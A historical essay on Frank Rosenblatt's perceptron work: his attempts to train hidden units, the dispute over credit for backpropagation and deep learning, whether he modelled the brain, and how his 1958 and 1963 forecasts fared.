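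Near the end of the book, Rosenblatt listed finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections as one of the problems for future study. He suspected that the local information rule was "incompatible with an efficient system of reinforcement" at those levels. Backpropagation refutes that suspicion, because it calculates a hidden unit's error signal entirely from information that his rule allows.

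His next experiments were even less like backpropagation. Rosenblatt (1963), in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2*, reported simulations in which he and Kesler no longer calculated errors for the A-units from their outgoing weights. If correcting the A-to-R weights did not fix a wrong answer, the program picked some A-units at random and changed their inputs to reverse their state. In the best version, it kept the change only if the R-unit's total did not move in the wrong direction. The program was less likely to pick A-units with large weights to the R-unit, which protected what the network had already learned.

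The task was to tell an E from an F anywhere on a retina of 20 by 20 points. With 50 A-units and six inputs to each, the average score over 32 settings was about 51%, barely above chance. With 100 A-units and twelve inputs to each, the best score was 85%, comparable to that of a network with 1,800 A-units in two untrained layers. In a separate test with bars, a perceptron whose original S-to-A weights made the task unsolvable found a solution after those weights changed. Each learning curve for the letters came from a single network and fluctuated widely, so the 85% may overstate how well the method worked. Rosenblatt thought the method considerably more effective than the earlier ones, though he admitted that the harder task made a direct comparison difficult.

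### Learning similarity in deeper networks

Rosenblatt expected trained A-units to be useful beyond a single task. He suggested "pre-conditioning" a perceptron by training it on several tasks with one kind of pattern, such as line figures. He expected it to then learn a new task with line figures faster than a randomly wired perceptron, because its S-to-A connections would have adapted to them. This resembles what is now called pretraining, but in the book it was a prediction, not an experimental result.

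For networks with more than one layer of A-units, Rosenblatt turned to methods that did not send errors back. Adding fixed random layers did not help generalisation. His colleague Joseph found that with enough layers and the right number of connections, each pattern activates a statistically independent set of A-units. This makes difficult distinctions easier, but two patterns that largely overlap then have no more in common in the final layer than two that do not overlap at all.

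Rosenblatt's first solution was to build similarity into the wiring. Each A-unit in the second layer took input from several first-layer A-units, whose connections formed the same pattern at different places on the retina. It switched on if any of them did. A response learned for a square in one position would then tend to carry over to squares elsewhere. This is close to the shared weights that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used to distinguish a T from a C, except that Rosenblatt chose the connection patterns at random and did not train them. In simulations from 1963, Rosenblatt and Kesler found that the largest such networks averaged about 98.6% on the bar task after five training patterns.

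The same volume describes a five-layer model based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. It had 18,000 detectors for lines and edges, then 2,000 units that each combined nine similar detectors, then 1,000 randomly connected units. Only the final connections, to the R-unit, learned.

Rosenblatt's second solution was a network that could discover similarity for itself. He observed that objects persist and move, so successive images are often views of the same thing. Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962), in *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II*, analysed a network that could learn from the order of its inputs, without a trainer to name their categories. Each second-layer A-unit has one fixed connection, from a first-layer A-unit that can switch it on, and adjustable connections, initially zero, from all the first-layer A-units. An adjustable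 connection grows when its first-layer unit is on at one moment and its second-layer unit is on at the next, and all the adjustable connections gradually decay. If a square on the left often comes just before a square on the right, the first-layer units that respond to the left square become able to switch on the second-layer units that respond to the right one.

Block and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions, such a network can sort patterns into two classes using only the order in which they appear. For a class of *K* patterns, one condition is that the chance that the next pattern comes from the same class exceeds *K*/(*K* + 1), or about 91% for ten patterns. All the patterns in a class then activate the same second-layer units, so correcting the response to one member of each class is enough to label every pattern.

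The effect could extend to shapes that the network had not seen during this stage. After the network had seen many other patterns move from left to right, a response it learned for a new shape on the left would carry over to the same shape on the right, provided the new shape overlapped some of the earlier patterns more than others. But the grouping could go too far. In Rosenblatt's numerical example with three patterns, two that often followed each other ended up activating exactly the same units, so the R-unit could no longer tell them apart.

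These results were mathematical, and Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that quantitative studies of actual cases were not yet complete. Some critics doubted that the network would settle at all, because a random sequence will eventually contain a run of patterns long enough to disrupt what the network has learned. The mathematician Harry Kesten answered them in the 1963 volume by proving that if the steps between patterns are short enough, the network will very probably be close to its predicted state at any given time.

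For this proof, Kesten replaced the abrupt threshold with a continuous function. In an editor's note, Rosenblatt welcomed the change as more realistic, because a biological neuron becomes active gradually as its input rises. Backpropagation later depended on graded units, but Kesten and Rosenblatt used them in a layer that learned without error signals.

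## Was Rosenblatt vindicated? The claims and the objections

When Rosenblatt died, his colleagues did not know whether his work on perceptrons would lead anywhere. Richard O'Brien, the founding director of Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, said that "we still don't know whether in fact he was on the right track". In *Perceptron*, a book that mixes biography with experimental poetry, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reply that he was, though it took decades to find out.

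### The case for vindication

Others have made stronger claims for Rosenblatt. In a 2019 conference paper, "Who is the Father of Deep Learning?", Charles Tappert of Pace University argued that it was Rosenblatt, because he had developed and explored the basic ingredients of today's systems. Cornell claimed the same year that the perceptron had come 60 years too soon. Oregon State University's *Brief History of Perceptron Algorithm*, a page for students, repeats both claims.

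Such tributes often understate what Rosenblatt built. The Oregon State page and Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman* (2026) both describe the basic perceptron as a single neuron. That description fits one R-unit and its trained weights, but it leaves out the Mark I's 512 A-units.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) established a Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2004. Its Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society counts him among the founders of neural networks. The award has gone to Hinton, to Sejnowski and, as Bostonia reported in 2017, to Stephen Grossberg, one of backpropagation's best-known critics. The award also covers work on fuzzy logic and evolutionary computation, so it is better evidence of Rosenblatt's standing than that any one idea is correct.

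Dobson and Mosteirin make the boldest claim of descent, writing that large language models are at their core the same technology that Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. Two short programs in their book show how much that claim leaves out. The first is a simple perceptron that sorts 100 irises into two species from four measurements of each flower. Its five adjustable numbers stop changing after three passes through the data. The second does the same job with modern tools, using two hidden layers of 64 units each and about 4,600 adjustable numbers trained by backpropagation.

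Both programs compute weighted sums and correct their weights by comparing their answers with the right ones. These methods go back to Rosenblatt, but training the hidden layers by gradient descent does not. The first program has no A-units, so it is simpler than the perceptrons he studied.

### What deep learning settled

In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs under Yann LeCun trained a network to read handwritten ZIP codes. Much larger networks became practical only later, with graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once, and the internet's supply of text and images. Today's language models are built from repeated blocks. In each block, a step called attention combines information from different words, and a multilayer perceptron then processes the result for each word. Backpropagation trains the weights in both parts, and the largest models have many billions of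 weights.

This is strong evidence against Minsky and Papert's expectation that hill-climbing would almost always become impractical on large problems. In an interview with Olazaran around 1989, Minsky still maintained, wrongly, that backpropagation "cannot learn anything difficult" and usually got stuck at a local minimum. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that networks with enough computing power have in practice overcome many of the theoretical limits that critics had held against connectionism.

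The 1969 theorems still hold, because they concern perceptrons with restricted, untrained A-units. Minsky's complaint about the lack of a theory also still holds, since researchers found out what large networks could do mainly by building them.

It is harder to say how much of the success belongs to Rosenblatt. *The New Associationism* (2026) attributes it to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, usually in specific forms such as the transformer, rather than to neural networks in general. A defender of Rosenblatt can answer that he had also argued for training the hidden units and for building similarity into the wiring. But the claim that he came 60 years too soon implies that he lacked only better computers. A faster computer would have run his 1962 procedure more quickly, but his threshold units would still have lacked a usable slope.

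### Who invented backpropagation?

If deep learning's success depends on backpropagation, the inventor of backpropagation has a claim to the credit that rivals Rosenblatt's. In 2020 Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, objected to the Honda Prize crediting Hinton with the invention. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

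Schmidhuber credits the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, who in 1970 described an efficient way to carry derivatives backwards through any calculation made of many small steps. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, not neural networks, but a network's forward pass is such a calculation. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber also calls Alexey Ivakhnenko, rather than Rosenblatt, the father of deep learning, for publishing the first general learning algorithms that worked for deep networks, in the 1960s.

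Control engineers had related methods even earlier. LeCun wrote in 1988 that some of their algorithms resembled backpropagation so closely that one could credit it to Lev Pontryagin, who worked on them in the late 1950s. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, another neural network researcher, pointed to a 1969 book by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho and suspected that nobody had yet found the earliest version. LeCun in France and David Parker in the United States each published a similar method for neural networks in 1985, apparently independently. Neither publicly disputed who deserved credit. LeCun wrote of the 1986 work that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm".

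Paul Werbos did dispute the credit. As a doctoral student at Harvard in the early 1970s, he developed a method he called dynamic feedback, essentially backpropagation. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, proposed replacing threshold neurons with graded ones, and said this got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By his account, Minsky found the work unpromising. Minsky brought up the idea in his own interview without being told of Werbos's account, and called it "not a good discovery". Werbos's thesis committee accepted the method only after he applied it to a problem in political science.

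In 1981 Werbos proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Smith turned him down and later moved to the System Development Foundation, where he helped finance the PDP group. Werbos accuses nobody of plagiarism, but he believes the idea spread from him by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after the group published. Smith had reviewed a paper in which Werbos described the method, so he could have passed the idea on, but Olazaran gives no evidence that he did and leaves the claim as an allegation.

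None of this changes Rosenblatt's share of the credit much, because if Schmidhuber or Werbos is right, the credit moves from the 1986 group to someone else who calculated gradients. Dobson and Mosteirin do credit Rosenblatt, describing backpropagation as an idea he sketched and others "twice rediscovered", first Werbos and then Rumelhart's group. Rosenblatt's procedure was more than a sketch, but "rediscovered" is too generous, because the procedure did not contain the calculation that the others found. His former student George Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, likewise saw no indication that Rosenblatt had ever considered gradient descent on a squared error.

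### Did the 1986 group draw on Rosenblatt?

When the Salk Institute (2012) announced Sejnowski's award, it said Rosenblatt's work had "influenced and anticipated" much of the modern field. These are separate claims, since a writer can anticipate an idea without later researchers having read him.

The shared name does not show that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams took backpropagation from chapter 13 of *Principles of Neurodynamics*. Olazaran traces the idea to that chapter, but his evidence is the 1962 text itself, which establishes that Rosenblatt came first but not that anyone in San Diego used his work.

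The mathematics suggests that the 1980s learning rule came from Widrow and his student Ted Hoff rather than from Rosenblatt. Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer changes each weight in proportion to the size of the error, which amounts to gradient descent on the squared error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called this the delta rule, extended it to hidden units with the chain rule of calculus, and named the result the generalised delta rule. Rosenblatt's error correction used steps of a fixed size.

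The group certainly knew of Rosenblatt, since Rumelhart and Hinton co-wrote the opening PDP chapter, which honours him. They may have read chapter 13, or picked up the phrase from someone who had, but a general debt to his vision is not evidence that they borrowed his procedure.

The evidence for a broader influence is better. David Tank, who later became a prominent neural network researcher at Bell Labs, read *Principles of Neurodynamics* as a physics student at Cornell in the 1970s. He told Smithsonian magazine that the book was inspiring and "basically the first textbook on artificial neural networks." Around the same time, he saw one of the laboratory's experimental perceptrons sitting unused in a barn.

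Rosenblatt also influenced the field through his critics. Werbos presented his method to Minsky as an answer to *Perceptrons*, and the 1986 chapter addressed a problem raised in the same book. Both methods were meant to overcome limits that Minsky and Papert had found by studying Rosenblatt's machine.

### A brain model or a useful machine?

Useful machines may not be the right test of whether Rosenblatt was vindicated, because he meant the perceptron mainly as a model of the brain. Nagy thinks that people who praise the Mark I for recognising letters miss the point. Commercial machines could already read print several years earlier. Rosenblatt cared that the Mark I learned from its mistakes, because he wanted to know how a brain takes in information, stores it and uses it later. In 2011, Nagy judged that many of the problems Rosenblatt had studied were still unsolved.

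By this standard, the success of backpropagation may count for little, given Grossberg's objection that a brain could not copy its forward weights for the backward pass. Olazaran replies that Rumelhart's group never claimed to be modelling real brain activity, and that critics had made similar complaints about Grossberg's own networks. This defends the group but not Rosenblatt, who did claim to be modelling the brain. Nagy, more sympathetically, guesses that if Rosenblatt had thought of gradient descent, he might well have found an argument for its biological plausibility.

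The objection also applies in part to Rosenblatt's own procedure. It needed only the sign of each A-unit's outgoing weight, which is less than backpropagation needs. But some signal had to carry that information back, and Rosenblatt did not identify a biological mechanism for this.

Researchers now widely use deep networks to model brain activity and behaviour. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) argue against judging this approach by the failures of particular networks. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that the core of a research programme is often not directly falsifiable, and that a programme should be judged by whether it keeps producing new insights. On that view, Rosenblatt's approach to the brain is still productive. But this standard is lenient, because a programme can be productive for a long time even if its central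 idea is false.

Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, divide connectionism at about 2010, when deep networks became practical for many scientists. Classical connectionists built models to work out what their theories implied, and accepted that a model could fit the data well without being the true explanation. Modern connectionists tend to treat prediction as the goal, and some hold that understanding a phenomenon mainly means being able to predict it. Rosenblatt belongs on the classical side. He chose simple networks so that he could analyse why they behaved as they did, and a large network that predicts brain recordings without explaining them would have answered few of his questions.

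Researchers do not agree about the mind either. Some cognitive scientists, among them Steven Piantadosi, argue that language models are now the best theories of human language. On the other side, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the 1988 objection remains unanswered. Deep learning has shown that networks of simple units can produce behaviour once thought to require explicit symbols, but not whether people produce it in the same way, which was the question Rosenblatt cared about.

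### Scoring the forecasts

Rosenblatt's predictions are easier to check. Some appeared in the press and in *Research Trends*. Dobson and Mosteirin quote several more from a talk he gave at Northwestern University in June 1963, after he had complained about the newspapers. He told a reporter that within five years it would be possible to build a machine that did everything an office secretary and receptionist did. He added that a machine would soon be able to hold a conversation, and would respond to the name Polonius by discussing the finer points of *Hamlet*.

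| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise people and call out their names | New York Times report, 1958 | Achieved |
| Translate speech instantly into another language | New York Times report, 1958 | Achieved |
| Read handwriting and obey spoken commands | Rosenblatt, 1958 | Achieved |
| Perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control | Rosenblatt, 1958 | Partly achieved: networks can learn without labelled examples, but people still design the training |
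| Reproduce itself on an assembly line | New York Times report, 1958 | Not achieved |
| Be conscious of its own existence | New York Times report, 1958 | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Do all the work of a secretary and receptionist by 1968 | Rosenblatt, 1963 | Missed by decades; AI now does much of the office work |
| Converse about *Hamlet* | Rosenblatt, 1963 | Achieved, about 60 years later |

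Rosenblatt's claims have held up better than his critics in 1970 would have expected, and he was wrong mainly about timing. But he had little evidence for them. At the 1958 press event, the simulated perceptron learned to tell squares on the left of its visual field from squares on the right. After 30 or 40 examples, it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. This result gave no indication that a larger version would translate speech.

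The forecasts that came true lend some support to Rosenblatt's method. Many supporters of symbolic AI also expected machines to translate and converse, but Rosenblatt expected them to learn from examples by adjusting connections, as the systems that now do these things do. He was right about the general approach, but the forecasts do not vindicate his particular networks or learning rules, which nobody ever scaled up to such tasks.

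Dobson and Mosteirin think it unclear precisely who oversold the perceptron. They treat one newspaper's description of a machine able to identify things "without any human training or control" as a reporter's mistake. But Rosenblatt had used those exact words in *Research Trends* that summer, so the reporter was probably repeating the laboratory's own claim. The New York Times also reported Rosenblatt as saying that conscious, self-reproducing brains were possible in principle. The publisher's summary of *Perceptron* is closer to the evidence, since it blames Rosenblatt along with his backers and the press.

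In Dartmouth Libraries' *Writing Frank Rosenblatt Back Into AI History*, Dobson argues that people want language models to solve the same problems they once wanted the perceptron to solve, because they imagine both as universal machines, and that neither could do everything expected of it. The two are similar in the expectations they raised but much less so in their performance. In 1958 the public heard predictions of machine translation but saw a machine tell left from right, whereas users of language models can test the translation themselves.

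### History as the winners write it

Rosenblatt's reputation has risen and fallen with that of neural network research. Pamela McCorduck gave him barely two pages in *Machines Who Think* (1979), one of the first histories of AI, and quoted an unnamed scientist who called him "a press agent's dream". She relied heavily on leading researchers in symbolic AI. Dobson and Mosteirin regard her book as part of Rosenblatt's erasure from the historical record. Dobson told Dartmouth Libraries that any history of modern AI without Rosenblatt is "impoverished".

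Olazaran's explanation is that when a scientific controversy ends, the winners' interpretation comes to look like plain truth, and the losers find it ever harder to make their arguments seem plausible. He borrows the sociologist Harry Collins's comparison of accepted knowledge to a ship in a bottle. Once the glue has dried, it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks. In a later article, Olazaran applied this to the perceptron, arguing that the official story that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks hopeless helped to legitimise symbolic AI, and that the revival of the 1980s led people to rewrite that story.

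His argument about why the winners of the 1970s would portray Rosenblatt as a showman applies to the new version too. Today's winners have reason to portray him as a prophet, since a neglected founder gives a young field a longer and more dramatic past. Papert complained of this as early as 1988, in an essay available on The Daily Papert. He said the PDP volumes slipped into the tone of a fairy tale when they described "Minsky and Papert's day". The label "father of deep learning" also encourages people to look in Rosenblatt's work for whatever later succeeded and to overlook the rest, such as his theories of memory and his random corrections. Dobson and Mosteirin themselves warn that calling anyone the father of an invention hides the many other people involved.

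Olazaran goes too far in claiming that technical superiority is only ever a result of a controversy's ending and never its cause. Historians can change how much credit Rosenblatt gets for speech recognition, but whether a network can recognise speech doesn't depend on their account. The rewritten history could not persuade anyone outside the field until trained networks had outperformed hand-written rules on tasks that both sides considered important.
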